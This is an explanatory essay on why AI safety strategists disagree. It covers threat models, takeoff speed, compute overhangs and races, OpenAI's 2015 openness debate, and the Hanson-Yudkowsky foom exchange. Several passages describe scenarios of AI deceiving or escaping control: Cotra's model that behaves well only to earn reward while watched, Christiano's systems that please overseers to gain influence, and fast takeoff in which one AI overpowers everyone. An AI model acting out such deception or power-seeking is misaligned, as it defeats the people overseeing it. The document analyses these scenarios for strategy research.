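# Strategic disputes in AI safety and the scenarios behind them

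## How the same values can lead to opposite strategies

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. It began as a small circle of academics and bloggers and now includes university groups, non-profit institutes, government bodies and teams inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Much of its technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Many people in the field think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and they want to prevent it.

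People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have given opposite advice on how to do it. Some have urged laboratories to publish their research, while others have urged them to keep it secret. Some have called for a halt to training stronger models, while others who were just as worried founded companies to train them. Differences in values and temperament explain part of this disagreement, but much of it comes from different pictures of how the catastrophe would happen, which can lead people with the same aims to opposite policies.

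### What goes into a threat model

Such a picture is usually called a threat model. It is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including what fails, how fast, through whom, and with how much warning. Rohin Shah's slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, written while he was at DeepMind, divide a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI then leads to disaster.

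Shah complained that the familiar accounts had either a development model, which explains how powerful AI gets built, or a risk model, which explains what goes wrong, but not both. The old story of a machine that grabs power and resources while maximising some goal has a risk model, from which remedies follow, such as building a machine that optimises only mildly. But it has no development model, so nobody could judge how likely engineers were to build a maximiser. The forecast that language models will grow into powerful AI describes a plausible path but not what goes wrong on it, so no remedy follows. In Shah's own candidate, which had both models, networks trained on varied tasks acquire general skills, the world changes (a pandemic, say), and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Someone who believes this will want to search for bad cases before release and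 inspect the network's internals for the concepts it has learned.

In disputes about strategy, the most important difference between threat models is usually the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow or gradual one lasts years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, describes three positions. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and each step has visible effects before the next one arrives. On the rapid view, systems that can do most of the research themselves start a feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, which could finish inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed. A third camp expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas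 to hold progress back for a decade or more even after AI has automated research. Governments and safety researchers can respond to what they see if takeoff lasts years, but protections have to be in place beforehand if it lasts weeks.

The term "slow takeoff" causes confusion because people define it differently. Sarma and colleagues note that for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries. For the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, a pace most people would call extremely fast.

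The number of developers near the front matters almost as much. A single project far ahead of the rest could slow down when it chose to, but it could also gather a frightening amount of power. If ten projects are nearly level, restraint by one achieves little unless the others join in. The think tank CFG arranged its five scenarios for advanced AI along these two axes, speed of progress and concentration of development.

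People with the same values can also favor opposite strategies because they disagree about who will do the damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and from systemic risks, which emerge from the interaction of many systems and institutions. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist learning virology from an AI wants as few people as possible to have the strongest models. That policy does much less for someone who fears loss of control, in which AI systems cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, because the strongest model could still escape from its own makers. The distinction between misuse and misalignment is itself disputed, and the researcher Richard Ngo proposed dropping it in a talk titled *Reframing AGI Threat Models*.

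People also disagree about warning signs, and it is easy to confuse whether warnings will come with whether anyone will be able to act on them. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which warnings do come. AI systems learn that pleasing their overseers is a good way to gain influence. Some then fail in public (for example, an AI-run company steals the money it manages). People understand roughly what is wrong, but by then they depend on the systems too heavily to do much about it. So a planner who counts on warnings also needs to believe that somebody will still be able to act on them.

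The last dispute, and perhaps the hardest to settle, is whether researchers can learn anything about dangerous models from today's. The DeepMind review also covers a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a company trains a model with human feedback on many kinds of task. The model works out how its trainers assess it and behaves well because good behaviour earns reward. Each visible fault the company corrects then makes the model look safer, regardless of what it would do once human control weakened. If Cotra is right, success with current systems may lead to overconfidence. Otherwise, experiments on current systems are the best safety research available, and there is a case for building such systems to study them.

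### Overhangs and races

Two mechanisms come up in almost every argument about slowing AI down, usually as objections to it.

A compute overhang is hardware that accumulates while training is restricted and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a scenario in which a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. A laboratory that starts a year late then has four times as many chips. It could progress at its original pace by using an eighth of them for research, rather than the half it would have needed originally. If it still used half, it would initially progress twice as fast, according to Gan's equations.

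AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for a pause to end in such a jump. The restriction has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way round it. Progress then has to be able to catch up with where it would have been, rather than resume at the old rate. It would probably catch up only partly, because developers learn by doing, and a huge training run goes better for a team that did a large one the year before. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds none, though AI Impacts doubts that any technology is similar enough to AI to be a good test. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it would make a pause less helpful than it looks.

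Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) stresses that competition can push everyone into unsafe deployment even though it is in nobody's interest. Gan (2026) quantifies this mechanism in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only a share of the extra danger, since a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. In his example, three racing laboratories pass through takeoff in 18 months, and a common rule that served their joint interest would extend this to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates the gap between the two figures, which varies with the other inputs.

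Two countries that both want to avoid extinction from AI may end up racing or holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, but if it is holding back, rushing would add 40 points of extinction risk, so you may well do better to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts. Both countries rushing is a stable outcome, and so is both holding back. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, adds that this reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other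 does.

### Two planners with one goal

A crux is a belief that a disagreement depends on. *Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines the term for a single person: C is a crux for B if changing your mind about C would also change your mind a lot about B. The word spread through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for one belief that is a crux for both.

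In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben are advising on whether the leading AI companies should stop training stronger models for a year. Both care only about avoiding catastrophe, and both put the risk at 20% without a pause. Anna thinks a year of extra safety research would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, while rivals catching up in the meantime would add 1. Ben thinks the research wouldn't reduce the risk and the rivals would add 3 points. Anna therefore supports a pause because she expects it to lower the risk to 16%, while Ben opposes it because he expects it to raise the risk to 23%.

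To find the crux, change one assumption at a time. The table gives all four combinations of their beliefs.

| Effect of safety research | Effect of rivals | Risk with a pause | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (Anna) | +1 (Anna) | 16% | Pause |
| −5 (Anna) | +3 (Ben) | 18% | Pause |
| 0 (Ben) | +1 (Anna) | 21% | No pause |
| 0 (Ben) | +3 (Ben) | 23% | No pause |

Anna would still want the pause if she adopted Ben's view of rivals, and Ben would still oppose it if he adopted hers. The crux for both of them is the value of safety research, because either would change sides after adopting the other's view of it.

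The crux can change. Suppose new evidence persuades both Anna and Ben that the research would cut the risk by 2 points. Anna now expects a net gain of 1 point from the pause and Ben expects a net loss of 1, so they still disagree about the pause even though they agree about the research. The crux is now their disagreement about the rivals. Whether a question is a crux depends on a person's other beliefs, which is one reason a dispute can continue after a question that looked decisive has been settled.

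Raising the starting risk from 20% to 40% for both would change neither position, because each depends on how much a pause changes the risk. The starting level matters only if the pause's effects depend on it. If research removes a quarter of the existing risk while rivals always add 1 percentage point, Anna's case for a pause fails once the starting risk drops below 4%. Other catastrophes also make little difference. Carlsmith puts the background risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, so a year's delay adds about 0.1 percentage points even if safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk.

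Each of these figures depends on a threat model. Anna presumably thinks that today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for a year of experiments to be useful. Ben may expect a system like the one Cotra describes, on which such experiments would be misleading, and he may think that several rivals are close behind. An overhang could increase the harm in Ben's estimate or reduce the benefit in Anna's.

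The disagreement depends mainly on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured, as Gan points out in the paper on risk ceilings. He also argues that, on Ben's view, a pause is worse than neutral even without rivals. Existing models stay in use during a pause, and each month of use carries some danger, so a pause that teaches nothing only prolongs the exposure. The effect of rivals has at least been estimated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because the follower had been advancing mostly by copying and would have less and less left to copy. On that figure, a one-year pause by the leader alone would use up its whole lead. But the 12 months are again a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted his model to match it.

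Few real disputants are as alike as Anna and Ben, but some have similar values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. It compares, among others, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. Across about 7,500 pairs of opposed arguments on existential risk, forecasts and claims about cause and effect made up two-thirds of the underlying disagreements, and values made up 11%. The sample is limited to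 one podcast's guests, and the software had to infer many value judgments that speakers left unstated.

### Four questions to ask of a dispute

People arguing about AI strategy rarely write out their calculations as Anna and Ben did. Four questions help reconstruct those calculations, whether the dispute dates from 2008 or 2026.

1. What scenario did each side assume? Often the participants argued about a policy and left the threat model for the reader to guess.
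2. What observation would separate the two scenarios? It has to be something that one side expects and the other does not. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what fraction of AI research AI systems carry out. Even that is ambiguous, since more automation might be needed merely to keep progress at its present rate, and the best data sit inside the companies.
3. Did anyone name that observation at the time? A prediction made in advance can fail. An interpretation made afterwards can nearly always be stretched to fit.
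4. What has happened since, and does it favour one scenario over the other? Plenty of striking events are just what both sides expected.

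## OpenAI's 2015 case for openness and its critics

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that planned to share its research freely. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Both took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but within weeks, others who shared their worry were telling them that openness would make a catastrophe more likely.

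### The founders' argument

OpenAI's launch statement (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be distributed as widely and evenly as possible. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) qualified this goal by saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording. The copy now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

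Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex post attacking them, quotes the interview at length. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that many was probably better. Altman feared a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. Levy asked whether open research might also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said the really bad case was one overwhelmingly powerful AI that malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands, with nothing to counteract it.

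For this to work, progress has to be gradual. Other AIs can restrain a dangerous one only if they are about as capable when it acts, and they won't be if one project's AI goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful in a month. Openness also has to produce many comparable systems, although publishing code doesn't give people the computers to run it. And defenders have to be roughly as strong as attackers. A crowd can usually stop a man with a knife, but outnumbering the attacker helps less against an engineered virus if making one is cheap and protecting people from it is expensive.

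Altman nearly stated the last of these assumptions in his remark about Dr. Evil. The launch statement did not discuss speed, except to say that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The founders also assumed that whoever had an AI could control it, and their best-known critic attacked that assumption.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) appeared six days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines well-meaning people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, though a small mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

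Alexander's argument about AI starts with two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test it for as long as necessary, while Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving the careful side enough of a lead to finish testing. Publication removes that lead, because when Dr. Good works out the principles, posts them online and stops to test, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on, and the most careless developer in the world ends up setting the pace for everyone.

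People can survive this sort of carelessness if AI improves slowly. Google Maps occasionally directs a driver off a cliff, and Google patches it. If AI improves quickly, which Alexander calls a hard takeoff, a system as smart as a cow on 1 January might be building a ring around the sun on 1 February. Tests on the cow-level system would reveal little about its successor, which might also resist any attempt to patch it.

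Alexander's case therefore depends on two separate questions, how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. He discusses three of the four combinations directly. The entry for slow takeoff with difficult control is an inference from the rest of his argument.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness keeps any one owner from gaining too much power | Developers have time to find faults, but careless ones also have the design |
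| **Fast takeoff** | The first user could overpower everyone, so publishing helps a Dr. Evil | A careless developer launches an AI that nobody can stop |

He also doubted that concentrated power was as dangerous as the founders believed. He argued that a government would break up a company that was becoming too powerful, unless the company's AI could overtake the state before officials noticed. That would be a fast takeoff, in which case there would be reason to keep the research from Dr. Evil even if the AI were perfectly obedient. This reply is weaker than the rest of the post because it assumes that the government would want to limit concentrated power rather than seek it for itself.

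Part of the disagreement is about values. Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he did not consider a Google takeover nearly as bad as human extinction. Someone who thought permanent tyranny was almost as bad as extinction could accept his whole account of takeoff and still want some openness. Alexander also gave no probability for a fast takeoff. In the version of his essay published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, he said he thought AI would improve very quickly and be very hard to control, but in the Slate Star Codex version he only asked what would happen if it did.

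### The email of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Alexander's post to Musk on 2 January 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had an interest in the answer because open research could help rivals catch up with DeepMind, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

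Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He accurately summarised the post's argument that if takeoff is fast and making an AI safe adds to the work of building it, anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use OpenAI's published research to build an unsafe AI, which would quickly become overwhelming. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

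Sutskever's email shows that OpenAI's leaders knew what their policy depended on. It doesn't show that they expected a hard takeoff, because he accepted only a conditional claim and gave no view on how likely a hard takeoff was. He still called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, but "for recruitment purposes", which was not the reason the founders had given Levy. His plan to become less open later required OpenAI to recognise that powerful AI was near while it still had time to change course, but a hard takeoff might give little warning.

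The email stayed private for eight years. In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, describing it as a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). On 5 March OpenAI (2024) responded with a blog post quoting the email as proof that Musk had never thought the mission included open-sourcing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at virtually every intellectual task). The quotation in the body of the post begins after the sentence about hard takeoff and stops before the remark about recruitment. The correspondence collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* still had Hassabis's name blacked out, and the name became public through documents from the 2026 trial.

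OpenAI's public commitment to openness was never quite absolute. In November 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine, saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the draft. An early mission page from OpenAI also expected formal processes for keeping some technologies private. An attentive reader could have learned from this that openness had limits, but the draft to *Wired* still argued that many comparable agents could keep a bad actor in check, and it did not mention takeoff. Alexander had stated the crux publicly within a week of the launch, but the founders' agreement that it mattered became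 public only through litigation.

### Bostrom on the effects of openness

Nick Bostrom published a fuller analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, later in 2016. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought nearly any increase in openness would be good in the near term, because free software lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, companies might invest less if they couldn't profit from their discoveries. A single laboratory that published more would still probably speed up progress, and he expected faster progress to be beneficial on balance for a while.

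Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. The control problem is roughly what is now called alignment, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls an AI to use it for the common good. He gave little weight to openness making AI arrive sooner, since one laboratory's publications would change the date only modestly. He gave much more weight to how openness would affect the race between developers.

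If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test, and the work can't start until the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead has time to do this, but one with a month's lead has to skip the work or let a less careful rival take over. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a developer well ahead can use the slower AI and keep its lead. This version of Alexander's argument relies much less on a hard takeoff. It still assumes that being first matters a great deal, but the final stage could last months or years.

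Bostrom agrees with OpenAI's founders that openness makes a small group less likely to gain control of the future. But it doesn't make everyone equal, because computing power matters more when algorithms are freely available, and rich companies and governments have more of it. If computing power is already plentiful and only ideas are missing, openness could instead help a small group.

Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which each researcher finds a given key idea at rate *r* per year. One researcher working for *y* years finds it with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If an AI needs *k* such ideas, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. With invented values of 0.1 for *ry* and ten for *n*, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed when five ideas remain to be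 found, and about 7 times as likely when one remains. If teams work in secret, each must find all five ideas itself, which strongly favours large teams, whereas a lone researcher might supply the last idea if everybody publishes.

He was sceptical of the founders' idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely. A balance of power among AIs might also not protect humans. He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species living alongside them. He also worried that some future technology, such as a cheap engineered microorganism, would favour attack over defence, which would make a world of many independent powers very dangerous.

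Openness benefits safety mainly by allowing outside scrutiny. Developers get much more feedback about whether a system works than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, and treated openness about code and science separately.

He also considered the plan in Sutskever's email, presumably without having seen the email. A laboratory that starts open and closes later might avoid most of the harm from openness, because the research it published early would have spread by the final stage anyway. But if it can close whenever it likes, rivals have no reason to trust its openness as a promise to share the eventual benefits. OpenAI couldn't fully keep the option to become secretive while also making a binding commitment to spread power.

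### Whether OpenAI started a race

Later critics objected to OpenAI's existence more than to its publications. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, quotes the charge that an AI race was the one thing everyone in the early 2010s had been trying to avoid. On this view, creating a second well-funded laboratory to beat DeepMind removed whatever chance DeepMind had to go slowly. Alexander had suspected something similar in 2015, when he called OpenAI an act of desperation by people who no longer expected developers to cooperate.

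The founders believed they were in a race. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that they wanted to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that on launch day Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counter-offers. The next day OpenAI raised the salaries of its founding team by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk wrote that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

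Altman had given the main reply before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The job market offers some support. *Wired*'s 2016 feature, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, reports that a Microsoft research executive had said about two years earlier that a top AI researcher cost more than a top quarterback prospect. Companies were already competing hard for talent, but OpenAI could still have made the competition worse, and nobody can observe how DeepMind would have behaved without it.

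The founders' fear of DeepMind is also open to challenge. Musk thought its success would mean one mind ruling the world. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reports that Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish" and said its staff were simply scientists trying to do good. However, he was defending his old employer, and good intentions in 2015 would not have guaranteed that Google would later use AGI well.

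### From open research to open weights

OpenAI retreated from openness for both financial and safety reasons. According to its 2024 post, the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Musk left in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm and initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, citing both safety and competition. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer asked whether the move away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps bad for business, and Altman hinted at new open models. The court ruled against Musk in 2026, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* notes, but the verdict cannot settle whether openness makes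 AI safer.

The current argument is about open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Releasing weights gives away more than publishing a scientific paper does, because the recipient doesn't have to train the model. Nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, a category dominated by Chinese developers. Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

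Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open models. He called the less capable ones "a public good". He thought stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do little to hinder hostile governments or criminals. But he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

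Amodei thus accepts the 2015 case for wide distribution up to some level of capability. Above that level, he seems to doubt that defenders will keep up with attackers. His emphasis on chips fits Bostrom's point that computing power matters more once algorithms are freely available. He also shares the founders' fear of concentrated power, though he worries about an authoritarian state holding it and they worried about Google.

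The signatories' assumptions are harder to identify, because companies can oppose restrictions for commercial reasons. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. Taken at face value, their position holds only if widely available models help defenders at least about as much as attackers, or if restrictions would do more harm than the models. But Google and OpenAI do not apply Altman's 2015 argument to their own best systems. Like Anthropic, both still depend on selling access to closed models, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would want the most powerful AI to be available to everyone.

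Takeoff speed, which decided the matter for Alexander, hardly appears in Axios's account of the 2026 dispute. The argument is now closer to Levy's question about Dr. Evil, and it depends on how capable a model can become before releasing it helps attackers more than defenders. Amodei's position requires such a threshold, but Axios does not report that he gave a figure, or that the signatories named a test whose result would lead them to support restrictions.

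## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outrun the world

Scott Alexander's case against openness was strongest if one project's AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a month. In late 2008, seven years before OpenAI's launch, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether that could happen. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky works at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI with goals people could safely live with. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, and its title includes the nickname for Yudkowsky's scenario, "foom".

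Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it carried almost unprecedented risk, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

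### Returns that compound inside one project

Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean that an AI would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. It could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to invent a better way of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old method, it can install the new one and then do all its work with a better memory, including work on its own design. People have never been able to upgrade their own minds this way. Farming and science gave humanity more people and better methods, but human brains stayed roughly the same.

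Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total receipts grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If you buy more bonds with it, growth is proportional to what you already have, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially, as e^(*mt*). He used the comparison to illustrate why he expected past trends to break once the results of research started improving the researcher, though he didn't think equations this simple could describe a real AI.

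Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom causes *k* further atoms to split on average. If *k* is 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in total and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, as in the first reactor in 1942, the reaction keeps growing. In that reactor it doubled every two minutes. Self-improving software had so far behaved like a pile with *k* below 1. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed might bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, also made less and less progress. Yudkowsky expected programmers to improve an AI by hand until its improvements triggered enough further improvements for it to take off. He thought a smooth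 path between fizzling out and exploding would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns.

The uranium analogy explains how a small change in an AI could have huge effects, but not how fast they would come. An economy that reinvests its profits also keeps growing, yet it takes years to double. The value of *k* could also fall, because each discovery may leave harder ones behind. Yudkowsky's evidence against sharply diminishing returns came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as you would expect in a primate of our size, and natural selection produced it without insight and without visibly slowing down. But he conceded that intelligent designers might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

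His argument also required the gains to stay inside one project. People couldn't copy them, because nobody can install a better memory algorithm in a human brain, and he expected rival AIs to have such different designs that they would have little to trade. High speed would also make small leads decisive. If researchers running as software think 10,000 times as fast as people, a 50-minute lead gives them almost a year of extra work.

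### Innovations that spread through an economy

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve its tools, use them to make still better ones, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

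Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse does not design better mice. Engelbart's tools did not change his colleagues' brains, so each improvement led to too few further improvements. If that is right, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about an AI that can redesign itself.

Hanson also appealed to the history of growth. He counted perhaps four occasions when much faster growth had appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The pattern suggested that another was due within a century or so. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month, much faster than the four-year doubling in Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Hanson therefore expected rapid change, but he thought the world would speed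 up more or less together.

Hanson thought so because the more recent transitions had been less unequal. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival. Early humans could not pass their better brains to chimpanzees, because species rarely exchange useful genes. But people could copy farming and industry from one another, so the pioneers gained a smaller advantage. He asked what would stop innovations in AI from spreading in the same way.

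Yudkowsky objected that human brains had produced the recent trends, so nobody should extrapolate them to a time when something much faster was doing the research. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own theory ought to fit history too. That theory ranked improvements to the process of invention, such as writing and science, above ordinary inventions. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky said his theory was about how fast useful knowledge builds up, which population and output measure only indirectly, and that he had never meant to predict growth rates.

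Hanson's evidence was thin, since he had four cases at most and historians dispute what caused them. But Yudkowsky's theory was hard to test. Hanson also put the chance that his pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half, so the pattern alone cannot support his estimate of an under 1% chance of a single AI's sudden rise. That estimate depends on innovations continuing to leak.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, challenged this using Hanson's own favoured scenario, in which engineers copy human brains into software before anyone writes an AI from scratch. Once running a copied researcher costs less than hiring a human one, the first project to get there can run millions of copies, limited only by its hardware. In Shulman's model, the amount of research done each year equals the project's hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its software, and research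 raises that efficiency. This feedback may be slow with little hardware but explosive with ten times as much. Hanson replied that a profitable product makes its owner richer but no better at inventing the next one, and that anyone else with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that the same money would buy rivals far less research as long as the design stayed secret, so the dispute was largely about how long a project could keep its design secret.

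### What each man wanted people to do

If one AI is going to overtake everyone, its goals matter more than anything else, and there may be no chance to correct them afterwards. Yudkowsky therefore wanted researchers to work out how to give an AI good goals before anyone ran a system capable of taking off. He didn't expect trade to restrain an unfriendly AI, because an AI that valued sharing its technology at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000 would choose to take over.

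Hanson wanted to preserve what he called "systems of peace and property", in which the winners of a competition rarely do the losers much harm. He thought anyone worried about a runaway winner should promote the conditions that keep competitors from getting far ahead, including shared technical standards, leaks of information, antitrust law and firms owning shares in each other. He also warned that people who describe a technology as a war for total victory can start one, because others will arm themselves in response. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later, which is advice that suits a gradual takeoff much better than a fast one.

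Hanson and Yudkowsky recommended different strategies mainly because they expected different scenarios. Hanson agreed that if Yudkowsky's scenario were correct and nobody could stop the other projects, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly AI first. He said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition in that case. Yudkowsky likewise said that without a fast takeoff he would pursue other plans, such as enhancing human intelligence.

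Differing values explain some of their remaining disagreement, which could have persisted even if they had agreed about takeoff. Yudkowsky found a future without any central authority abhorrent, because competitors would waste the universe's resources fighting over them and nobody could ensure that slavery was prevented everywhere. He wanted some kind of constitutional world order even if minds improved slowly. Hanson was more worried about the war that might be needed to create one.

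### A few deep insights or a great deal of content

Hanson and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights into how to think, and how much from an enormous stock of particular knowledge. If a few insights are enough, the team that finds the last one could leap ahead. But no small team can produce enough knowledge alone if intelligence consists mostly of that, so teams will trade it with each other.

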